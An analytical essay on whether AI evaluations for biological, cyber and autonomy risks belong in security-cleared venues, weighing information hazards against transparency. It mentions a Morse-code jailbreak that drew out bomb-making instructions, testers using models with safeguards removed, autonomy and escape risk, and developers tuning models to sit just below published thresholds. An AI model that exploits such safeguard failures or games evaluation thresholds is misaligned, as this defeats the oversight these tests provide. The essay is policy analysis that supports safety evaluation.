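# Information hazards as a reason for closed national-security venues for AI evaluation

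## The argument for closed evaluation venues

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or will do when asked. Companies evaluate their own models before release, and governments now test some too, chiefly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Many of these tests measure abilities that worry security services, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or could act on its own for long periods and escape human control (the "autonomy" risk).

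Some officials and analysts hold that tests of this kind belong in restricted settings open only to people with security clearances. They argue that a realistic test of a dangerous ability has to contain some dangerous knowledge, so publishing the test would also publish that knowledge. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The alternative would be to develop the tests through the ordinary technical standards process, in which committees circulate drafts and agree on a text. How much secrecy the hazard justifies depends a good deal on what an evaluation consists of.

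### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose, hypothetically, that a government tester wants to know whether a model can break into a badly protected computer. She builds a small practice network, cut off from the internet, that imitates the booking system of a fictional public library. She hides the line "the heron is on the roof" in a file that only the librarian's account can open, and the model's task is to find it. She builds twenty networks like this, some easy and some hard.

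The answer key for each network contains the hidden line and the tester's notes on how to reach it (for example, the librarian reuses an old password, which is saved in a forgotten backup file). With these notes, the tester can see how far a model got before it failed.

The next step is elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools and training that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. The tester could type the task into a chat window, or she could give the model a command line, room for notes and instructions that a skilled colleague has spent weeks refining. A commercial model might refuse to break into anything. Partly for that reason, developers often give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's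 centre for testing frontier models.

The tester counts a network as solved if the model returns the hidden line in at least five of ten attempts. She decided in advance to treat a model as dangerous if it solves at least ten of the twenty networks. The model solves three in the chat window and twelve with the command line and the refined instructions. If she had stopped at the chat window, she would have recorded a false negative, a result in which a dangerous ability looks absent although the model has it. Because twelve is over the threshold, the developer might respond by delaying the release, giving early access to people who defend networks, or adding safeguards and asking for another round of tests.

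Real evaluations also need baselines, the comparison scores used to interpret a model's result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria in six groups, one of which covers baselines. If a novice solves two of the library networks alone and eleven with the model's help, the difference is the model's uplift.

The tester could put nearly all of the library test on a public web page without hurting anyone. That would spoil the test, though, because the next model might see the answer key in its training data and score twenty out of twenty. Testers call this contamination, and they guard against it by keeping test material from developers and the public, which requires only ordinary confidentiality. The test would pose an information hazard only if the practice network copied, say, a real water company's system, with a flaw that nobody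 had yet repaired. The answer key would then give instructions to an attacker. People who defend secret tests often worry about both problems, but only the information hazard is a reason for security clearances.

### Standards committees and cleared rooms

An open consensus body, such as the international bodies ISO and IEC, is a standards organisation that circulates drafts among many members or the public and whose members adopt the final text by agreement. In June 2026, for example, ANSI, the American standards institute, used *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) to invite industry, government, academia and civil society to join consensus work on managing frontier AI risks, including cyber and biological threats.

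A closed venue is an evaluation setting whose organisers restrict who can take part or see the methods or results, usually by requiring security clearance. One example is the classified process for testing AI models' cyber abilities that President Trump ordered in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Standards committees and cleared teams compete less than the argument suggests, because a committee mostly writes documents about how others should test and manage risk, while a cleared team mostly runs tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, weighs conflicts of interest and the skills and information that the work requires, and includes government-led development among four possible approaches. Who writes a test doesn't determine who may read it, since a government could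 publish its test and a company could keep its own secret.

### Five premises

The argument for closed venues breaks into five premises and a conclusion.

1. Some information in these evaluations is hazardous.
2. Open consensus bodies would have to publish it.
3. A cleared venue would contain it.
4. No less restrictive arrangement would do as well.
5. The harm avoided outweighs what secrecy costs.

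Conclusion: tests of AI systems for biological, cyber and autonomy risks belong in security-cleared, restricted venues.

Premise 1 is probably obvious for some material, but a document about a dangerous subject is not necessarily dangerous. For any given task or answer key, a defender would have to show that a reader could use it to do some harm that they could not already do with a search engine, a textbook or a publicly available model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) warned early on that running and reporting such evaluations could spread dangerous capabilities, and that some of the research might need very high-security conditions. This warning is reasonable and comes from people who design evaluations, but it does not measure how much any particular disclosure would help an attacker.

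Premise 2 depends on the phrase "would have to". A defender needs to show that a standards body's rules, or its members' need to read what they vote on, force hazardous detail into the published text. A standard could, without including such detail, require a company to test for network intrusion, keep a record of its elicitation method and let an independent expert inspect that record.

Containment, the subject of premise 3, depends on the particular buildings, networks and people involved. Clearance limits who may enter a room, but it does not by itself stop an insider from talking or a foreign intelligence service from breaking in, and the developer's own staff may already know much of the material. Containment also requires that the information stay hard to obtain elsewhere. If a few university groups could work out the same method in a month, keeping it in a cleared venue would do little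 to contain it.

Premise 4 is the hardest to defend because it covers every alternative to closed testing. A defender has to show that each one, including reports with the hazardous passages removed, restricted annexes, and outside reviewers with clearances, either leaks hazardous information or spoils the test. Much of the published disagreement about closed testing is about this premise.

Premise 5 requires putting the harm a closed venue avoids and the venue's drawbacks on the same scale, at least roughly. One drawback is losing some of what testing is meant to provide. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, lists verifying companies' claims and supporting public confidence among the benefits of independent evaluation, and outsiders get less of both when they cannot see the work. The comparison should also count only the harm avoided beyond what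 the next best arrangement would avoid. If a carefully redacted report already removes nine tenths of the danger, only the remaining tenth counts in favor of the closed venue.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. The premises are not really independent, because a standards body that could withhold dangerous details, contrary to premise 2, would be a less restrictive arrangement of the kind that premise 4 rules out. The figure is therefore only a rough caution against accepting the premises one at a time. The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to information hazards. A government may want a closed venue because its tests draw on secret intelligence, or because a company will not hand over an unreleased model without protection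 for its trade secrets.

### The strong version and the weak one

The claim that evaluations should be secret has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the whole process must be closed, including tasks, methods, thresholds, criteria, participants and outcomes. In the weak version, some of the contents must be closed and the rest can be public. For the library test, supporters of the weak version would hide the answer key and perhaps the refined instructions. Supporters of the strong version would also hide the threshold of ten networks, the model's score of twelve, and possibly the fact that anyone had tested the model.

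Premise 1 covers only *some* information, so it more naturally supports the weak version. To reach the strong version, a defender has to add that the hazardous parts cannot be separated from the rest, or that the rest is hazardous too. This has some merit, since a developer could aim to stay just under a published threshold, and a published result could show a thief which model is most worth stealing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* also raises the concern that rival developers might behave less responsibly if they saw each other's results. These considerations seem strong enough to justify withholding some numbers, but it is harder to see how they would justify hiding the rules of the process.

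### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

US officials have come closest to the strong version, though more through their actions than through any stated argument. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026, in a story the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the executive order. In the order, Trump cited the "new national security considerations" that advanced AI brings. The Journal's unnamed sources also said that some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing.

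In August the White House also withheld its framework for working with AI companies, although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official was claiming discretion over what to release, which leaves open whether anything in the framework would help an attacker.

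*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution essay, makes a much fuller case for closed venues. Zelikow and his co-authors separate the safety of commercial products from the question of what hostile states or criminals could do with the best AI available. To study that question, evaluators must push models into doing what an enemy might train them to do, and may even have to build models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". The work may also need secret intelligence that companies do not have. Zelikow and his co-authors want governments to regulate the security of such testing as they do for research on the most extreme biohazards.

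Their proposed venue is a coalition of allies, arranged in circles. The small inner circle would do the sensitive threat assessment. It would grow out of the partnership between the British and American AI safety institutes (the American one later became CAISI and, in autumn 2026, CAISSI). Each further ally would join on its merits, and membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance would not bring automatic entry. A larger circle would include a group of countries that supply AI computing hardware, in which China would be welcome, and a wider community of safety institutes. An international scientific panel, also including China, would form a still wider circle and pool what researchers know. What the inner circle learns should help the outer ones. The institutes would first publish analyses and voluntary guidance, which would shape international norms and, "over time", formal technical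 standards like those of ISO.

Zelikow and colleagues firmly support a closed venue, but only for one part of the work. Their case rests on the danger of building offensive abilities and the need for government data, not on the fear that a standards body would publish dangerous details. They would leave formal standards until later because the research has yet to mature. They also insist that evaluators explain their judgments in terms that mean something to anxious citizens, and they warn that the habits and laws of national-security work, such as arms-export rules, are "bound to obstruct" cooperation between countries. The American framework of August 2026 partly supports that worry. It went only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so allied governments outside the process had to guess at its contents. *Domestic frontier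 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for allied institutions, is also less secretive than current US practice. It anticipates that safety institutes will share results at least confidentially with partners, and probably with the public too, after cutting or anonymising some details.

Most American critics of the framework hold some form of the weak version. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* gives the plainest statement of the hazard, which is that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could give attackers a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems. It also includes the complaint that if everything is confidential, customers and smaller developers cannot judge whether the government applies its rules consistently. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, agrees that the government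 should withhold whatever could help someone mount a cyberattack, but argues that "specific, targeted restrictions" would achieve this and sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model. A Semafor columnist compares the process with drug approval and car safety, where nobody accepts secret tests, and adds that the government may not yet have much of a method to keep secret.

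Others accept the secrecy but want checks on it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu would keep the benchmark classified but have federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, assess it. She also wants public criteria for the organisations that get early access to models. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of the process, with a classified annex if necessary. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contains a comparable rule for researchers who withhold their own findings. A committee with an outside member reviews each restriction, and the researchers publish the basic reason for it along with the fact that it exists.

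De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the case for review before release and asks for a public process. Her model is export control. For decades the US government published the key length at which encryption software came under its rules, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The comparison is helpful, but hacking ability is harder to measure than key length. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model, and De Mooy concedes that developers can keep training below such a threshold or improve a model's abilities afterwards without crossing it. She would therefore use a public threshold only to decide which models the government examines, and rely on tests whose details can stay secret to judge how dangerous those models are.

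## What an information hazard is, and which parts of an evaluation carry one

Premise 1, taken literally, is easy to defend, since a single hazardous answer key would make it true. Determining how much of an evaluation is hazardous is harder, and the usual definition of an information hazard is too broad to settle that. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) counts the potential spread of harmful true information as well as its actual spread, so even a file in a safe can pose a hazard. The definition also sets no minimum level of harm. Bostrom's examples range from the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon to his grandfather letting slip the results of football matches that Bostrom's father hoped to watch later. He set out to list kinds of harm, and did not assess how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. A defender of closed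 venues who shows that a document poses an information hazard in his sense still has to make those assessments.

### Five ways for a document to do harm

Bostrom sorts hazards by the harm they cause and also by the way the information travels. For evaluations the second list is more useful, because it shows why a document can be dangerous without containing any instructions. Five of its six headings matter here. (The sixth, evocation, is about vivid wording that sets off bad states of mind.)

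A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The nearest equivalent in an evaluation is an answer key that contains a working exploit for an unpatched vulnerability.

A general idea can be enough to enable harm, because a well-prepared reader can work out the details. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, and adds that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to try it. Suppose testers report that a model did far better at breaking into networks once they split the work among several copies of it. Even without the prompts or code, a competent hacking group would then know what to build.

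An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public. An adversary has many possible ways of doing harm, and anyone who points out the most promising ones saves him the search. This is a problem for safety testers because their job is to focus on the worst threats. A ranked list of the laboratory steps where novices usually fail and models help most could include only steps found in textbooks and still help an adversary.

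Template hazards come from processes and ways of organising work that others can copy. A hacking benchmark includes practice networks, a scoring program and a routine for running thousands of attempts. With small changes, a team could use all of this to train a model to hack better. People who fear that detailed benchmarks would give attackers a roadmap are largely worried about this kind of hazard.

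Signalling hazards come from what the act of communicating reveals about the sender. If a government laboratory suddenly asks its contractors for questions on one obscure toxin, a rival intelligence service can guess what the government is worried about, even if the questions themselves are harmless.

Secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two more serious cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they were useful and started its own programme. American alarm about bioterrorism later prompted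 al-Qaeda to start one too.

### What publication adds

Lewis and colleagues don't think anyone can sort biological information into safe and secret, because most of it has both good and bad uses, and how hazardous it is depends on who might misuse it. Their test for high risk is that the information must give someone a significant capacity to cause harm beyond what is already widely available. This marginal test is the most useful tool a sceptic has for examining premise 1.

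A rough formula makes it easier to apply. For one group of possible attackers,

added harm = n × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where n is the number of people or teams in the group, p₀ is the chance that each succeeds without the document, p₁ is the chance with it, and H is the harm that one success does. Suppose an answer key describes an unrepaired flaw in a real water company's system, and that experts can find the flaw without much trouble. One foreign hacking unit has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding by itself and a 95 per cent chance with the key. Two hundred hobbyists each have a 0.1 per cent chance alone and a 3 per cent chance with the key. Publication then adds 0.05 of a successful attack by the unit and 5.8 by the hobbyists. The unit's attack would have to be more than a hundred times as harmful for it to matter as much.

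The numbers are invented, but Lewis and colleagues describe the same pattern. They think people can share easily discovered hazards widely when the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, because those misusers probably know them already. Publicising even an easily rediscovered insight is risky when misusers are numerous and unskilled, since many of them would never have found it alone.

Clearances exist largely to keep out capable adversaries such as foreign intelligence services, but much evaluation material adds little to what those adversaries can do. Keeping the same material from hobbyists mostly requires that nobody post it. The argument for clearances is much stronger for material that even a capable adversary would struggle to produce, such as a flaw that took a new model and weeks of computing to find.

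The 2018 paper uses the open literature as its point of comparison, but an attacker can now also ask an AI model, which raises p₀. An answer key adds little if a freely downloadable model already solves the task reliably, and much more if no available model can. So an answer key tends to be most hazardous when the tested model fails, while an elicitation method tends to be most hazardous when the model succeeds, because the method is then what brings out the ability. However, commercial models often refuse dangerous requests, so an attacker can't always get a model to do what it is capable of. The attacker also has to know what to ask, and a good set of test questions would help with that even without the answers.

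Lewis and colleagues add that when a harmful project needs several pieces of information, one piece is less hazardous the more of the others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. That piece may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result. They advise extra caution with information that can replace something an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment. The hazard can also grow if a necessary technique is about to become much cheaper, so a reviewer's judgement about a test may later understate or overstate it.

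One of their cases shows how hard the test is to apply. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a paper on an altered mousepox virus that killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Since mousepox is related to smallpox, some experts thought the paper could only endanger people. Another Australian group replied that anyone could have predicted the result, which would mean publication added nothing. Australian officials leaned towards publication partly because other scientists might otherwise make the same discovery by accident, with a more dangerous virus.

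In the other case, researchers reported in 2013 that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, which limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. Other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism and reported that an existing antitoxin did work. Secrecy had delayed the discovery of a mistake about how dangerous the toxin was. The case is weak evidence for full publication, though, because the mistake was found by sharing samples with only a few more laboratories. Lewis and his co-authors also think the hazard mattered less here than with mousepox, where the worst outcome is a catastrophe for civilisation.

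### Why a disclosure is hard to undo

An agency that withholds a method this year can publish it next year, but one that publishes now cannot recall the copies, some of which may already be in the training data of the next generation of models. This is a good reason to be careful when the size of a hazard is unclear. Lewis and colleagues agree that uncertainty usually calls for caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. They also point out that information clarifying the hazard is then very valuable, so someone competent has to be able to examine it. Irreversibility matters less where the hazard expires. Once a water company repairs a flaw, for example, it makes little difference that the description is still online.

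The risk of harmful publication also rises with the number of people able to publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, it takes only one person with an overoptimistic estimate to go ahead, even if everyone else judges the step correctly.

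Suppose that several laboratories hold the same elicitation method and that the true value of publishing it is −1, measured in units of the typical error in their estimates. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each laboratory has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication to be worthwhile. The chance that at least one of N laboratories does so is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

which, without rounding the 16 per cent, comes to 29 per cent for two laboratories, 50 per cent for four, 58 per cent for five and 82 per cent for ten. None of them is careless or selfish. A real case may be the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism was probably known to only four governments until the late 1970s. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that nuclear secrecy kept the public from scrutinising policy, so they pieced the mechanism together and printed it.

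The curse is an argument about who should decide whether to publish, rather than an argument for secrecy. If the same five laboratories decided by majority vote, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall from 58 per cent to about 3 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues also show that the model works in reverse when any one member can block an action. If publication would be worth +1 and each of five agencies has a veto, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one wrongly uses it. A closed venue that releases results only when every participating agency agrees will therefore tend to release too little, even if everyone in it is sensible.

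The calculation also assumes that people act on their first estimate. A laboratory that knows about the curse can ask why nobody else has published and set a higher bar. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues find that the best bar is an estimated value of 0.54 for each of two people and 1 for each of four. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, criticises the common idea that the curse applies to agents however they reason. The criticism seems right, although real laboratories often do not know how many others hold the same material.

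Bostrom and his co-authors themselves raise another worry, that many admired acts were unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. One reply they consider is to count the votes of outsiders too. In AI testing, too, a vote among cleared people would leave out nearly everyone who depends on the result.

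### An evaluation taken apart

Testers could publish or withhold each of the eight parts of an evaluation separately. The ratings below are judgements about how much each part would add to what a reader could already learn from a good library and a chatbot.

| Part | What a reader could do with it | Strength of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario (who attacks, with what help) | Choose a more promising method or target | Low in outline, high if it gives critical steps or names weak points |
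| List of abilities tested | See which skills the testers think matter | Low, somewhat higher if ranked |
| Tasks | Practise, train a model, or learn what to ask one | Low for invented tasks, high for copies of real systems or real weapons work |
| Answer keys | Follow the solution | None for invented tasks, severe for some real ones |
| Elicitation method | Draw the same performance out of a model | Low for a summary, high for exact prompts, tools and training recipes |
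| Scores | See which model is most worth stealing or misusing | Low |
| Thresholds | Tune a model to stay just below the line | Very low for attackers, though developers could exploit them |
| Known safeguard failures | Use them at once on a public model | High until the developer fixes them, then low |

The best evidence for the low ratings comes from the drafting of *STREAM (ChemBio)*. McCaslin and her co-authors consulted biosecurity specialists, outside evaluators and people who knew the companies' own testing, and they changed or removed criteria that these experts flagged as potentially sensitive. The final standard still calls for developers to publish the threat scenario, the number and format of the questions, the grading process, summary scores and the score ranges that would count as evidence of danger. This evidence rests on expert judgement rather than a measurement of what attackers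 learn, but it covers biology and chemistry, where people worry most about publication.

McCaslin and her co-authors also give examples of information they would not want published, including details of critical parts of an attack and little-known facts about specific pathogens. Most of this would be in the tasks and answer keys. Their sample threat scenario leaves such information out but still includes the attackers' education (at most an undergraduate science degree), their budget (about $15,000) and the broad class of agent, and it describes laboratory technique as a major barrier for many such people.

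Threat scenarios get riskier to share as they get more detailed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records support for sharing the broader insights from risk models more widely but limiting detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted technical bodies. Some participants thought a model's structure is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

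Unfortunately this is not true of elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, treats some work on assessing dangerous abilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities, rather than just testing for them, could be sensitive to share. But outsiders need to know about elicitation to spot a false negative. In the library test from the previous section, the model solved three networks in a chat window and twelve with better tools and instructions. A reader who saw only the first result would want to know how hard the tester had tried. The tester could answer most of that question by publishing the kinds of tools used, the number of attempts and the weeks of work, without the instructions themselves.

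The hazard of describing a known safeguard failure depends unusually heavily on timing. The Singapore agenda mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a failure researchers discovered only after the system's release. Until such a failure is fixed, a single sentence describing it gives anyone a working attack. After the fix, the same sentence is a useful warning to other developers, although their systems may have the same fault and they need time to check.

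### Four other reasons for secrecy

Officials often keep parts of a test secret for reasons that have little to do with what an attacker could learn. Each reason applies to different material and for a different length of time.

Contamination justifies hiding the tasks and the answer keys, but not the threshold, the scores or a general account of how the tester built the networks. The secrecy can end when the tester retires the test, and publishing it then lets outsiders check her earlier results. Early in his paper, Bostrom lists accepted reasons for keeping people ignorant, such as measuring placebo effects, and keeping a test from developers belongs on that list.

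Protecting an intelligence source may require hiding material that is harmless in itself. If one of the practice networks copies a trick that the government learned from an informant inside a criminal group, the group might recognise it and start looking for the informant, even if the trick is ten years old and useless. The origin of the task and any detail that points to it need protection for as long as the source could suffer, which might be decades. This is a proper reason for security clearances, but only for tasks that draw on such sources. The tester could sometimes rewrite such a task so that nobody would recognise it.

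A developer's trade secrets carry what Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard, the risk that a rival firm will obtain a company's knowledge and so weaken its position. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that details of the training data help evaluators infer which dangerous abilities a model may have learned, but that disclosing them increases the risks to intellectual property and security. The secret is in what the developer hands over, and usually not in the model's score. It has to stay hidden from competitors, so a non-disclosure agreement with the evaluators is mostly enough. The need for secrecy fades once rivals have caught up or the company has moved on to other methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* treats commercial confidentiality and information hazards as separate constraints on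 disclosure.

Embarrassment is the reason for secrecy that officials and companies are least likely to give. Bostrom counts it as a real hazard, since damage to a firm's reputation can cost billions of dollars. He also cites a study of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that publishing detailed transcripts discouraged members from voicing dissent. So there is some reason to let testers argue in private before they announce a result, and to give the developer a short time to correct mistakes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that evaluators will share their full findings with relevant staff at the developer before publication. None of this justifies hiding a bad result permanently. The workshop report on risk modelling describes a related problem with liability, in which companies without legal protection may have strong reasons to suppress information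 that would help others understand the risk.

Keeping one file secret can serve all of these purposes at once. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists security, intellectual property, legal and reputational risks side by side as risks that a developer avoids when evaluators publish less. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders for whom access to secrets is the main source of power. Outsiders can't read the file to find out which reason applies, but they can ask what event would end the secrecy, such as the developer repairing the flaw or the tester retiring the questions. An official who cannot think of any such event either is protecting something permanently dangerous, like a weapon recipe, or has not worked out the reason for the secrecy.

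### Two partial disclosures

Suppose the tester publishes everything about the library test except the answer keys. Outsiders can then test other models on the twenty networks, confirm that better instructions raise the score from three to twelve, and argue that a threshold of ten is too high. This is excellent scrutiny, but the answers won't stay secret. Hobbyists will solve the networks for fun and post their solutions, and the next model may train on them. The tester could then no longer rely on the test, even though attackers would have gained nothing from its publication.

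If one network copied the water company's system, hiding the answer key would do much less good, because a skilled reader could find the flaw by working through the network, as the model did. In biology the question alone can be informative, which is presumably why the sample test item in *STREAM (ChemBio)* blacks out parts of the question as well as most of the answer. The full elicitation method would also be public, and readers could try it on commercial models. Hiding only the answer keys therefore protects the invented tasks, which hardly need it, and does little for the tasks that copy something real. It would be better to withhold those few tasks, along with their keys and the exact instructions, and to publish the rest once the test is retired.

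If she publishes only the word "above" or "below", she discloses slightly more than under the most limited form of openness in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, where evaluators announce only which developer they reviewed, why and when. An attacker learns which models are worth his time, though he could probably have guessed that from the company's advertising. The public learns less than it seems to, because the same model was below the threshold in the chat window and above it with better tools. Outsiders couldn't tell whether "below" meant a safe model or a weak test.

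Even this small disclosure can reveal the threshold. A developer with a copy of the test could submit versions of its model that score higher or lower, and use each verdict to halve the range where the threshold might be. With twenty possible thresholds, it would need at most five submissions. The agency could prevent this by limiting submissions. A harder problem arises if the agency announces "below" but keeps quiet about "above" to avoid advertising a dangerous model. Readers would soon work out what the silence meant, and to prevent that the agency would have to keep quiet about some safe models as well.

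## How the danger differs between biology, cyber and autonomy tests

An answer key about a virus or a computer network can help an attacker, but a software company can often repair the network flaw within weeks, while a vaccine usually takes much longer to make and distribute. A hint about a virus mostly helps someone with access to a laboratory, whereas a working attack on a network helps almost anyone with a computer. An autonomy test probably does the most damage when it gets into the training data of the next model.

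The ratings below break down the earlier ones by field. They are judgements, supported by better evidence for biology and cyber than for autonomy.

| Part | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Low in outline, high with critical steps | Low, high if it names a real weak point | Very low |
| List of abilities tested | Low to moderate | Low | Very low |
| Tasks | Low for harmless stand-ins, high for real weapons work | Low for invented networks, high for copies of live systems | Very low, unless they copy a developer's own defences |
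| Answer keys | High for some, and lasting | Severe for some until the owner repairs the flaw | Low |
| Elicitation method | High | High | Moderate, because it may also improve a hacking agent |
| Scores | Low | Low | Very low |
| Thresholds | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Known safeguard failures | High until fixed | High until fixed | High until fixed |

### Biology

Biology testers mostly try to avoid the hazard before they write anything down, by using proxies, which are tasks that resemble dangerous work without being dangerous. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that directly testing whether a system can cause large-scale harm would itself be dangerous, and that anyone who uses a proxy has to show that it is a good one. If proxies work well, very little of a biology test needs to be secret.

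The best-known public attempt is now mostly of historical interest. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. They thought that private testing by companies and governments was holding back research on making models safer. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or one part of it. A cyberweapon, for instance, needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect machines, and a question can cover just one of these.

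Li and colleagues then dropped every question that subject experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields. The team also checked the release against American export-control rules with help from outside lawyers. They removed 122 sensitive biology questions and published 1,520.

Li and colleagues kept the 122 hazardous questions as a private test, which produced a useful result for premise 1. Two freely downloadable models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after the team applied unlearning, a training method meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The team checked only two models, neither at the frontier, and the match may not hold for stronger ones. The result is still fairly good evidence that testers can separate the hazardous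 questions in a biology test from the rest.

WMDP became outdated quickly. Yi-34B already scored 76 per cent on its biology questions, where guessing gives 25, which left little room to measure further progress. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did not include WMDP among the eight sets of biology-related tasks in its study of novices. WMDP's main value was probably as shared material for research on unlearning, which a secret test could not have supported.

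The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, measures practical skill more than book knowledge. *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the test, describes 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work, some of which rely on images. Virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the questions, which they meant to be "Google-proof", or hard to answer with a web search. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, got 43.8 per cent right, against an average of 22.1 per cent for the experts. It beat 94 per cent of the virologists on questions from their own specialities.

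These percentages look low partly because the scoring is strict. In Zhang and colleagues' format, each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick every true one and no false ones. A random guess would succeed about one time in sixteen with four statements and one time in a thousand with ten. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult any source except AI models and their colleagues.

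The test's designers do not seem to have released it in full, since Zhang and colleagues mention only two of their eight benchmarks as publicly released, and this is not one of them. Contamination would be reason enough to keep the answers private. Releasing them would probably also be somewhat hazardous, because they contain practical know-how that is hard to look up.

Publishing the scores helped defenders. The Center for AI Safety credits the paper with prompting the AI developer xAI to add safeguards. An attacker could have learned from the scores which model to ask, but probably little else.

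A score on written questions does not show what a person could do with the answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested people. Novices scored 27.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI help and 5.1 per cent with only the internet, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. The size of the gain is uncertain because the written tests relied on only ten people and some participants in the wider study had experience in testing language models. Zhang and colleagues describe their finding as an attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense, because it shows that models can lower a barrier to dangerous work. They published it without operational detail, but argued that hiding it would slow the development of safeguards.

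In a real laboratory the gain was much smaller. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety classifiers off. The others had only the internet. The primary endpoint was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three.

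This is weak evidence that AI gives no help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69 against 55 per cent). An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and today's are considerably stronger.

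The trial's openness matters more for premise 1 than its result. Hong and colleagues tested one of the most feared uses of AI, yet published the design, the success criteria, the results for each task, the analysis plan and the code. They could do this because every task used a harmless stand-in, such as a non-pathogenic virus that makes cells glow green. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing and authorised it. The board was not fully independent, since two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each had a representative on it.

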